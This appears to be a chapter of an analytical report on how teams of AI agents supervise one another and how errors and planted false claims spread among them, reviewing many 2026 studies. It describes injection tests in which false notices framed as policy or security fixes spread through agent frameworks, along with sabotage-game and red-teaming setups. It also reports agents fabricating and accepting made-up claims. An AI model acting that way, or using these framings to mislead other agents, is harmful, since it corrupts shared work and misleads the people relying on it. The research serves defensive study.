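No employer could reread everything an employee saw and did in a week. But an agent's harness can save every message, click and file, so a supervisor can open the original email instead of trusting a summary. With a complete log, the supervisor can check whether an agent had any source for a belief, though the log can't prove that the belief is true.

A company that rents models by the call can easily mix them, and doing so helps to some extent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and took majority votes among the programs. Majority votes among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the versions came from one model,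 the share fell below 30%.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of the same model found 43% of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model found 57%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. A cheap model from another company did no better than a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Song worked alone and could not verify some of the same-model records.

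The easiest safeguard is a check that does not depend on a model's judgment, such as running a test or looking up a bank balance. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in software, where a program can verify the output and errors show up quickly. They struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to check the output, and in long-term planning, where nobody can immediately say whether a plan is the best one.

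Cuadron and Gupta measured how much such a check helps agents working through chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Without the check, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. The researchers then ran hidden tests after every request and, when a test failed, told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more. Completion rose to 59%. Repeating this message soon brought little further improvement. For two of the models, naming the failing test once worked about as well as three rounds of repetition.

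Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the researchers told agents at random that correct work had failed, the work still passed after about 98% of the needless repairs. In the Sah and Stiglitz example, a good project that the hierarchy rejects is lost, but an agent can submit its work again, so a group of agents can tolerate a stricter check than a firm with impatient customers. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict model reviewers rejected about half of the correct code.

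Cuadron and Gupta add that in a team, the result of an outside check has to reach the agent that did the work. If the result goes only to the supervising agent, the worker receives just the supervisor's account of what went wrong.

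## Agent teams with and without a supervisor, measured from late 2025

Anthropic never compared its shop with and without a manager under the same conditions. In December 2025, a team from Google and MIT published such a comparison on shorter tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents and four types of team with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. (Yubin Kim, who led the work, is not the Kim who measured shared errors between models.) The first version covered 180 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. Fortune (2025) presented it as a guide for companies, some of which already had one agent check another's work, occasionally at a cost that made the automation pointless. A 2026 revision added two benchmarks and raised the total to 260.

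### One agent and four kinds of team

The study compared five structures:

- A single agent does everything in one loop and keeps the whole history in one context.
- In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a supervising agent called the orchestrator divides the task among three workers, reads their results and can send them back to work, for up to five rounds.
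- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its workers can also write to one another.

The equal budget keeps a team from winning simply by using more tokens, the units of text a model processes. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On Anthropic's own research tests, the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the variation in performance.

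The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The table gives the average share of tasks they completed. For the first three tasks, the independent teams' rates are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
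| Office work such as email and calendars (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding facts across many web pages (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

The supervised team beat the independent team on five of the six tasks, but it clearly beat the single agent only on financial analysis. The software and command-line results are the least certain, since each model attempted only 20 problems there.

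The supervised teams' advantage over independent teams does not prove that supervision caused it. An orchestrator divides the work, combines the results and checks them, and the study did not test these functions separately. Decentralized teams, which had no supervisor, also did well, completing 61% of the financial tasks, 66% of the office tasks and 33% of the crafting tasks. The independent teams probably did worse because their agents never saw one another's work.

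### What an error factor of 17.2 measures

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the first version, Kim and Liu (2026) report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. They describe amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that the independent teams were wrong 17 times as often as a single agent.

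Averaged over the six tasks, the single agents failed 54.5% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.8 times as often. Error amplification in the ordinary sense is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The paper calls this the task-level factor and puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table's averages give 1.14 for independent teams (62% against 54.5%) and 1.03 for centralized ones (56% against 54.5%).

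The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of a second, "trace-level" factor, which the researchers estimated from the agents' logs to measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. Decentralized teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. The researchers used one value per team structure for all six benchmarks. In their statistical model, the factor did not significantly predict success on its own once they accounted for the other measures of coordination, so it is a poor guide to how often a team will be wrong.

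Both factors are above 1 for centralized teams and higher for independent ones. A supervisor can therefore limit errors compared with agents that work unchecked, but the team still makes more errors than a single agent would.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of how this happens. Each of n agents does one part of a task and gets it wrong with probability p, and any uncaught error spoils the result. Without checks, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. If p is 10%, three unchecked agents fail 27% of the time. A supervisor that catches half of their errors lowers this to 14%, still above a single agent's 10%. The supervisor has to catch about two-thirds of the errors for three agents to match a single agent, and about 90% for ten.

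The calculation assumes that each part is as hard as the whole task. When a task splits into much easier parts, a team can outperform a single agent even with a mediocre supervisor or none, as the independent teams did in finance.

In the Google study, teams whose agents checked one another's work, with or without an orchestrator, had a factual error rate 22.7% lower on average than single agents. The reduction reached 31.4% in finance, where agents can compare figures. Teams whose agents worked independently had an error rate 4.6% higher than single agents. Orchestrators helped most with forgotten information. Agents working alone left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator.

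Making fewer factual errors did not mean finishing more tasks, because coordination used much of the budget. With the same total budget, a single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralized team took about 28. Hybrid teams took 44 turns, and 12.4% of their cases involved misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

### Why step-by-step tasks suffer

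In a task to craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything useful. Messages between the agents used tokens that the third worker could have spent on reasoning.

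Each step in such a task also depends on the state left by the previous step. A single agent has that state in its context, but a worker in a team has to rely on another agent's summary, which may be incomplete or out of date.

Financial questions are easier to split into separate tasks. One worker could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none needed the others' results to start. A single agent had to run these searches one after another and covered less material.

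Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The two benchmarks they added later fit the rule in 15 of 16 cases. But the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The rule depends on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and that interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The only finding that remained significant was that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well on. A low single-agent score also doesn't guarantee that a team will do better, as the web and command-line results show.

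### Newer models and weaker supervisors

Later models gave supervision a better result. On the web search benchmark, the researchers tested three models that they had not used to build their statistical model:

| Model | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% |

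All three did better with a supervisor than alone, although for GPT-5.2 the difference was small. The two Gemini models also did slightly better in independent teams than alone, so these teams are not always harmful, as they were elsewhere. The statistical model had earlier picked the best structure for 87% of held-out combinations, but here it was wrong every time because it always predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

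On the same benchmark, a weaker orchestrator with stronger workers did better than a stronger orchestrator with weaker workers. This was true within each company's models, by 42% to 37% for Claude, 23% to 18% for Gemini and 21% to 19% for GPT-5. The differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they are consistent with the fact that a supervisor cannot approve a fact no worker has found.

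### Teams that average away their expert

A group often includes one agent with better evidence than the rest, such as the only one that has read an email. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group without assigned roles makes good use of such a member. Four agents recorded their individual opinions, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

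Some of the tasks came from psychological research on human groups. The agents played survivors of a crash landing on the moon or a yacht fire, and they ranked 15 items by how much each would help them survive. One agent, the expert, received the reasoning behind the official ranking. On average, the team's ranking error was 79% larger than the expert's in the moon task and 56% larger in the yacht task. Telling the team who the expert was did not narrow the gaps, which were 82% and 59%. Human groups in earlier studies generally matched their expert once they knew who it was.

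The transcripts suggest why. In one discussion of the moon task, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list, partly because the spacesuits had temperature control. Another agent acknowledged "valid points" and proposed eighth place as a compromise. Gemini 3.0 Pro labelled such behaviour in the transcripts, and two people who checked 50 conversations agreed with 94% of its labels. In the moon task and a task about choosing a student president, teams that compromised more had larger gaps, and teams whose other members deferred to the expert had smaller ones. The pattern was not significant in the yacht task.

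Larger teams diluted the expert's input more, and the gap grew as teams went from two agents to four and then eight. But the same habit partly protected them. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the group's results hardly suffered.

These tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were small and already old. For five harder sets of questions, the researchers chose stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1%. That figure does not compare the team with its best member. It compares the team with a ceiling that counts a question as solved whenever at least one member would have answered it correctly. The comparison with the best single member looks quite different:

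| Questions | Best single model | Team | Team told who knows most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

With 100 questions per set, a gap of one or two points is negligible, so teams fell well short of their best member only in mathematics. The last column doesn't show that teams should defer to their most knowledgeable agent, because the researchers identified that agent separately for each question, which nobody could do in practice.

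A group can compromise on a ranking by settling between fourth and twelfth place, but it can't compromise on whether a mailing list exists. So although the expert study shows how a group can undervalue a well-informed member, it cannot explain why the Village's agents fully accepted a made-up claim.

### Groups of four, sixteen and sixty-four

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) gives every agent a little evidence instead of giving one agent all of it. Each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag and guesses the country. A red and white piece of Yemen's flag, for example, could come from Austria's. The agents then exchange guesses in pairs. Because the researchers choose every piece, they can distinguish a group that lacked the evidence from one that had it and ignored it. The study was partly a response to a July 2026 incident in which a few OpenAI agents wrongly concluded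 that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and the belief spread through a message board.

Among GPT-4o agents, accuracy peaked in groups of 16 and then declined. Small groups tended to agree unanimously on the wrong country, while large groups usually split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one run with the French flag, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

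The paper explains this with a model in which some agents hold a piece of evidence that settles the matter for them and the others copy what they hear. If a share *a* of all pieces points clearly to the true country, the chance that nobody in a group of N agents holds one is (1 − *a*)ᴺ. With Pavlova and Tanaka's illustrative values, *a* is about 29%, so four agents have a 25% chance of holding no decisive evidence for the truth, and 16 agents have a chance of less than 0.5%. But about 16% of pieces point just as clearly to the lookalike, so a large group almost always has committed members on both sides, and neither side can convert the other. The model reproduces the peak at 16 only when it also includes the mix of evidence measured in each run.

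In another version, eight agents reported to a manager that never saw any of the flag. With the same observers, a GPT-5.4 manager was right 57% of the time and a GPT-4o manager about 48%. The manager's model clearly mattered here, whereas stronger workers had mattered more in the Google study's web searches. The flag observers did little except report, so the manager had the difficult part of the job.

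Larger groups in the game were also harder to correct. Replacing one-eighth of the agents' pieces with a clearly informative one improved average accuracy by 40% in groups of eight and by about 17% in groups of 128. Claude Haiku 4.5 often abandoned the right answer as contrary messages accumulated in its memory, even when its piece matched only one country, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 stuck with it.

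Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than unanimous error, because some agents in a divided group still believe the right answer. They caution against applying results from a toy model directly to deployed agents. Still, a supervisor that sees a persistent minority has a reason to ask for its evidence, and it would have no such reason if the whole group agreed on the wrong flag.

### When a planner helped in 2026

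A supervising agent helped most clearly when it required evidence. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data. Adding a planner to direct specialist agents improved the results, most of all for GPT-5.5, which often answered on its own before looking at anything.

The researchers then tested whether the planner helped only by making the model work longer. When a single GPT-5.5 agent tried to answer too early, they rejected the answer with a short explanation and had the agent keep going. This agent typically performed about one action and then repeated its answer until its budget ran out. In 50% to 86% of runs, that was the answer it had given before looking anything up. On one benchmark, 5% of these runs used the web, compared with 98% of the runs with a planner. The planner asked for specific evidence, which the specialists had to return. Anthropic's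 shop manager, by contrast, had mostly heard reasons for an exception from the agent that wanted one.

Other results from 2026 suggest that teams help mainly when one agent cannot keep track of the whole task. In simulations, *OrchBench* (2026) varied the size of each agent's context. At 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.302 higher on average for quality than a single agent, which had to keep compressing its history. At 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 0.007, and the team did worse in 82% of model-problem pairs. Teams kept a large advantage only on problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent still had to compress its history 240 times on average.

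*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, with equal budgets for reasoning, single agents did better than teams on questions that require combining several facts. But teams became competitive when the researchers degraded the context.

A planner can also help with complicated office software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) paired a planning agent with one that carried out the plan, using the same model for both. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair scored 6.8 percentage points higher than a single agent on ERPNext, a business management system where records often depend on other records. The planner explored the system before either agent changed anything, so it could find information that an agent planning as it worked would miss. On ServiceNow, another platform, the single agent did slightly better, and it consistently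 cost less. The pair's advantage was mostly limited to weaker models.

An automated supervisor may also choose the wrong team. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined an orchestrator that could choose among several kinds of agent. It chose debating agents for 84.9% of science questions but only 79.2% of a harder set of mathematics questions. Someone who adds an orchestrator to prevent errors therefore also has to check whether it fits the team to the task.

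Some designs have no supervisor. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents have no assigned jobs. They publish findings to a shared store and build on one another's work. The researchers ran up to 128 agents this way. When they added an agent that failed at every step to a group of seven working agents, the group's score stayed at 19.4%. But the failing agent returned only error messages and published nothing. An agent that published a plausible fabrication would be a much harder test, and closer to what o3 did in the Village.

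### The Village's single agents

In the AI Village's few single-agent trials, Tekofsky found that one agent typically did about as well as the whole group. Google similarly found an average change of −0.3% from using a team, across all six benchmarks and every type of team, with large gains and losses cancelling out.

The Village result may be less favourable to groups than it looks. The Google study gave teams and single agents the same budget, whereas each agent in the Village has its own computer and its own share of the working hours. If the single agents worked the same hours as the group, the group used several times as much computing power for no clear gain.

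Village goals last for weeks and force agents to compress their memories repeatedly, conditions in which *OrchBench* suggests a benefit. But the teams in its simulations divided the work so that each agent had less to remember. Village agents often work on the same problem, as all four did with the contact list, so they have to compress much of the same material, along with any errors in it.

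## Experiments that plant a false claim among agents, 2026

In 2023 researchers hoped that language models would correct one another's mistakes. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multiagent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they agree. They reported that debate led to better reasoning and fewer false statements than using a single copy. If one copy made a mistake, the others' disagreement could prompt it to check its work.

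Debate can also lead an agent to abandon a right answer, since the agent learns what the others think but not which of them is correct. By 2025 several studies had found that language models conform to a group's opinion. Comparing teams with single agents cannot show how often this happens, because a team that fails may never have had the right answer. A more direct test is to take a question that an agent answers correctly alone, have other agents argue for a wrong answer, and then ask the first agent again.

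### False memories in a new conversation

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents “Misremember” Collectively*, ran this test on 13 models with 4,838 multiple-choice questions about history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialist subjects. They named the result after the Mandela effect, many people's false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s (he died in 2013).

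Each model first answered every question alone. A language model then picked the most plausible wrong answer to each question, and a group of agents argued for it. In the simpler version, agents without distinct roles took turns agreeing and offering misleading evidence. In the other, five agents had scripted roles. One proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one claimed everybody remembered it that way, one endorsed it in academic jargon, and one voiced doubts before giving in. The tested agent then read the discussion and answered the question.

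To test later recall, the researchers condensed the discussion into a short summary of its conclusions, then gave the agent only this summary as background in a new conversation. This step closely resembles consolidation in the AI Village.

For six of the models, the table shows how often each was wrong alone and what share of its right answers it lost under each kind of pressure.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Lost after plain agreement | Lost after scripted roles | Lost when given only a summary of the plain agreement |
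|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 27% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 35% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 40% | 49% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 46% | 56% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32% | 53% | 64% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 62% | 99% | 85% |

All 13 models abandoned some correct answers. Most abandoned fewer when they had only the summary. Xu and colleagues attribute this to memory decay, but the agent receives the whole summary, so nothing decays. A likelier explanation is that the summary leaves out the persuasive details, so the agent weighs a bare conclusion against what it already knows. GPT-5 rejected the bare conclusion almost every time, while Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the six, accepted it more often than the full argument.

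The published results for the remaining condition, a summary of the scripted discussion, contradict each other. GPT-5 was wrong on 17.6% of questions alone, and the paper reports that the group turned only 1.7% of its right answers into wrong ones. Its error rate afterwards could then be at most 19%, but the paper gives it as 39%. The results for ten of the 13 models in this condition are inconsistent in the same way, while those in the other three conditions are all consistent. The paper's claim that GPT-5 almost fully recovers from a scripted discussion is therefore doubtful, although its results for recovery from plain agreement are consistent.

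In tests, a single agent arguing for the wrong answer made GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku lose about 37% of their right answers. Seven agents raised the loss to about 56%, and adding more had little further effect. With scripted roles, the loss peaked at six agents, and with nine or more the models made fewer mistakes than they had alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that so many coordinated agents looked suspicious.

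Two kinds of instruction reduced the effect. Cognitive anchoring tells the agent to settle on an answer from its own knowledge first and justify any departure from it. Source scrutiny tells it to treat the discussion as possible persuasion and look for assigned roles and unnaturally neat agreement. When GPT-4o faced the scripted roles, its losses fell from 56% to 17% with anchoring and 25% with scrutiny. When it had only the summary of plain agreement, they fell from 37% to 16% with anchoring and 14% with scrutiny.

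Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting false claims also reduced its losses to the scripted roles, from 99% to 18%, but made it more likely to reject correct answers from its peers. When the whole group argued for the correct answer, the trained model abandoned that answer on 38.5% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 1.5% before training. Adding training examples of good advice from the group reduced this to 1.1%, while losses to the scripted roles were about 22%. Tests of sceptical agents should therefore include peers who are right.

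The peers in the main tests always argued for the same wrong answer, which real colleagues would seldom do. The questions also concerned facts that the models could have learned in training, whereas agents at work often exchange claims that no model could have learned there, such as whether a customer has paid. An agent told to start from its own knowledge has no relevant knowledge to use in such cases.

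### How one claim spreads through a group

Xu and colleagues surrounded one agent with a group that already agreed. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, instead started with one agent that held a false claim and tracked how many others adopted it.

In the paper, an agent has adopted a claim when its output states the claim or draws a conclusion that would fail without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. The adoption probability s_i(t) is the chance that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The average of these probabilities, S(t), is the expected share of the group that holds the claim. The group has reached false consensus when S(t) rises above a threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. The paper does not give a value for the threshold, so readers have to decide whether 60% or 90% of a group amounts to a consensus.

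An agent's adoption probability changes from one round to the next like this:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) f_i(t)

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, through forgetting or correction. The other quantity, f_i(t), is the chance that an agent without the claim picks it up. Every colleague whose messages the agent reads gets one try per round, and a colleague that holds the claim succeeds with probability β. The agent stays free of the claim only if all the tries fail, which gives

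f_i(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))

where the product runs over the colleagues j that agent i reads.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. In a one-way chain, β was 0.92 and δ was 0.005. In a fully connected group, where every agent reads every other agent's messages, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. A message may have more influence in a chain because each agent reads fewer of them. A codeword cannot be true or false, so these rates describe copying rather than belief. The model fitted the logs of real planted claims less closely.

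To see how the two groups differ, suppose the first of five agents always holds a false claim and no agent ever drops it, so δ is 0. In a chain with β = 0.92, the second agent has a 92% chance of adopting the claim in round 1. The third can adopt it in round 2 at the earliest, with a probability of 0.92 × 0.92, or 85%. The fifth cannot hear of it before round 4.

In a fully connected group with β = 0.37, the four other agents all hear the claim at once, and each adopts it in round 1 with a probability of 37%. In round 2, an agent that has resisted so far hears from the first agent again, and from three others that may have adopted the claim by now. All four tries fail with a probability of 0.63 × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³, or about 41%, so the agent adopts the claim with a probability of about 59%. Repeating the calculation gives the expected share of each group that holds the claim:

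| Round | Chain, β = 0.92 | Fully connected, β = 0.37 | Chain, β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 57% | 80% | 35% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% | 43% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% | 51% |

If the threshold for false consensus were 60%, the fully connected group would cross it in round 2 and the chain in round 3. Each message in the fully connected group is much less persuasive than in the chain, but every agent receives four per round. A chain with equally weak messages would reach only 51% by round 4. Each attempt to persuade in round 2 gives the claim another chance to spread but adds no evidence, because it traces back to the first agent's claim.

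Xie and colleagues also derive an early warning sign from the model. A claim held by few agents should spread if βρ(A) is greater than δ. Here A is a matrix recording who reads whom, and ρ(A) is the size of its largest eigenvalue, which reflects how strongly messages circulate. For five fully connected agents, ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025. For a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0 because no message returns to its sender, so the rule predicts no growth. In the researchers' own experiment, though, the codeword reached 92% of the chain. The rule, which the researchers describe as a heuristic, detects feedback loops but misses errors that agents pass down a line.

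### Planted notices in working teams

In a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions. They used six common software frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each. Every agent adopted the notice in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. The first agent was following its own instructions, but the agents assigned to review the work in some teams had no such reason to accept the notice.

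In teams with a supervising agent, how far the false claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In both frameworks tested, CrewAI and LangGraph, a claim planted in the supervisor spread to the whole team. A claim planted in a worker reached 15.9% of the team in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This suggests that a supervisor can contain a worker's mistake but will spread its own to everyone.

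The low figures may overstate how well the supervisors filtered the claim. Both teams had four agents, so a single worker that kept the claim would be 25% of the team. If the figures are shares of agents, the worker often never took up the claim, and the supervisor had nothing to filter.

The researchers also varied when a correction arrived. The team had produced one round of work containing the error by step 2 and 3.9 rounds by step 6. Late corrections therefore leave more work to fix, which fits what happened to the Village's files. The test did not measure whether late corrections fail more often.

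The wording of a claim mattered even more than its position. For this test, the researchers inserted the claim as an ordinary message. When stated plainly, it reached the final product in at most 12% of runs, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47%. The researchers then presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, which gave the agents a reason to comply but no better evidence. It reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

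### Tracing each claim to its source

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues built a software layer between the agents that records where each claim came from. The layer splits every message into single statements and compares each one with the statements it has already confirmed. It passes on statements that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a statement, the layer either forwards it labeled as unverified or checks it against outside evidence, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be.

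In the fastest mode, 89% of runs ended without the false claim in the final product, and in the strictest mode 94% did. The paper compares these results with 32% for teams whose agents reviewed their own messages before sending them. In a separate test of teams with no defence, only about 2% of runs stayed free of the false claim.

Self-review kept 73% to 100% of runs clean in the three frameworks tested when the false claims were plainly worded, but at most 19% when they were presented as policy or security fixes. An agent that accepts "per company policy" on first reading will probably accept it again when it rereads its own message.

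The layer worked because it blocked messages. When the researchers disabled the step that stops a message and sends it back, the share of clean runs fell to about 3%, although the layer still checked claims and used tokens to do so. A supervising agent that notices an error but cannot stop the message would probably do little good in such a team.

Stopping messages can also prevent agents from producing usable work. Two rival defences kept the false claim out of more than three-quarters of runs, but only 11% and 16% of their runs also produced something usable. The tracing layer preserved most of the useful work, but its strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens per successful run, compared with 13,000 for self-review. It also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose.

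### A chain that reduced its own errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in 500 runs without a planted claim. Chains of two or three agents wrote on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original request and everything the earlier agents had written.

The researchers split each response into single claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one, using a set of reference facts and a language model as judge. They averaged these scores into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. In the 250 chains of three agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

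The two measures can move in different directions because a later agent can improve the score by saying less. The researchers matched claims from one agent's text to the next and found that agents corrected 35% of them and made another 19% less wrong. The agents preserved 21% of the hallucinated claims and made 7% worse. They also deleted 11% of claims and overcorrected 4%, meaning that a true claim was distorted or lost. Some of the improvement therefore came from correcting errors, and some came from dropping material, including true material.

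Some of the fall from first to last agent probably also comes from differences between the models, because GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama 3 70B always went last. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama's exactly matches the average for last agents in chains of three.

The researchers also tried other orders. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with 0.418 when it came first in the main runs. On this comparison, reading earlier drafts improved the same model's score by about a fifth, less than the headline improvement of about 36% across the full chain.

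A single agent that could consult retrieved documents did not lower its hallucination score as much as the chain did, but it was more accurate than either the chain or an agent working alone from memory. Retrieval was therefore the better choice when the priority is a factually accurate final text.

### Why errors grew in some tests and shrank in others

A further study tested both conditions in one system. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six agents, running on three different models, answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. The amplification factor in this study is the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, so a value below 1 means that errors shrank. (It is unrelated to the team-against-single-agent factor in the Google study.)

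The factor was 0.94 without interference and 1.28 when one compromised agent introduced false claims in the first round. The group thus slightly reduced its own errors but increased the planted ones, which makes the results of Xie and colleagues compatible with those from the writing chains.

Jamshidi then compared three networks under attack. The factor was 1.18 in a ring, where claims travel only between neighbours, and 1.37 in a fully connected group. It was 1.45 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many connections and the rest have few, since a well-connected agent that accepts a false claim passes it to many others. Errors grew in all three networks, so the type of network affected only how much they grew. The exact values deserve some caution because two agents that coordinated their false claims produced a factor of only 1.12, less than one agent acting alone.

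The kind of error explains more. If one model misstates a fact about photosynthesis, the next has probably learned the correct one and can fix it, but no model has learned whether a company changed its data source last week. Agents that receive such a claim can judge only whether it sounds right and who seems to endorse it.

The two studies also measured different things. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over every claim in a text, and that average can fall while one important claim survives. Xie and colleagues followed a single claim. If that claim is among the fifth that pass from agent to agent unchanged, the writer's other corrections do little to help someone who acts on it.

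The chains also passed each text along only once, so an agent never saw its own claim come back reworded by another agent, as it can in a group that talks for several rounds. This probably matters less than the kind of claim, because Xie and colleagues' chains were also one-way and their planted notice still reached nearly every agent.

However, their plainly worded claims mostly disappeared, like many of the ordinary mistakes in the writing chains. The claims that survived came with a reason to accept them and could not be checked from memory, such as Sonnet 4.5's claim about Heifer in the Village.

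### Two agents and one doubtful signal

Agents can also reach a true conclusion by agreeing on poor evidence. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when 20 researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had persistent memory, email accounts and a shared chat. The study aimed to show that certain failures can occur and does not estimate how often they do. In one case, two agents confirmed each other's judgment based on a single doubtful signal, and the judgment happened to be right.

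The agreement added no evidence, although it looked like a second opinion. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and a signal correctly indicates which 70% of the time. If two agents had independent signals that agreed, their conclusion would be correct with a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If both agents relied on the same signal, they would agree even when it was wrong, so the probability would stay at 70% however firmly they agreed.

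A second agent confirms a claim only if it could have found out that the claim was wrong, for example by looking at a record the first agent had not used. Without such a check, the method is flawed even when the claim turns out to be true. Someone who reviews only the outcomes would count this case as a successful cross-check, and an agent that remembered it that way might rely on the first agent more readily the next time.

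Xie and colleagues' tracing layer avoids the mistake of treating repetition as confirmation. However many agents repeat a statement, the layer marks it as confirmed only if it follows from something already confirmed or passes a check against outside evidence.

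## Village agents that overruled records and people, 2026

The agents that searched for the contact list ran on models from the first half of 2025. By March 2026 the AI Village had 12 agents, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Tekofsky had already found newer models more truthful. The agents still adopted false beliefs that year, several times after contrary evidence had appeared in the chat or a person had told them the truth.

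### Voting out GPT-5

On March 5, 2026, the organizers asked the agents to build a browser-based role-playing game while some agents tried to sabotage it. AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) gives the rules. Each morning every agent privately rolled a die. An agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the code without the others noticing. Up to four times a day, the group could hold a five-minute meeting and vote on whom to remove. An agent that was voted out spent the rest of the day in a separate chat room.

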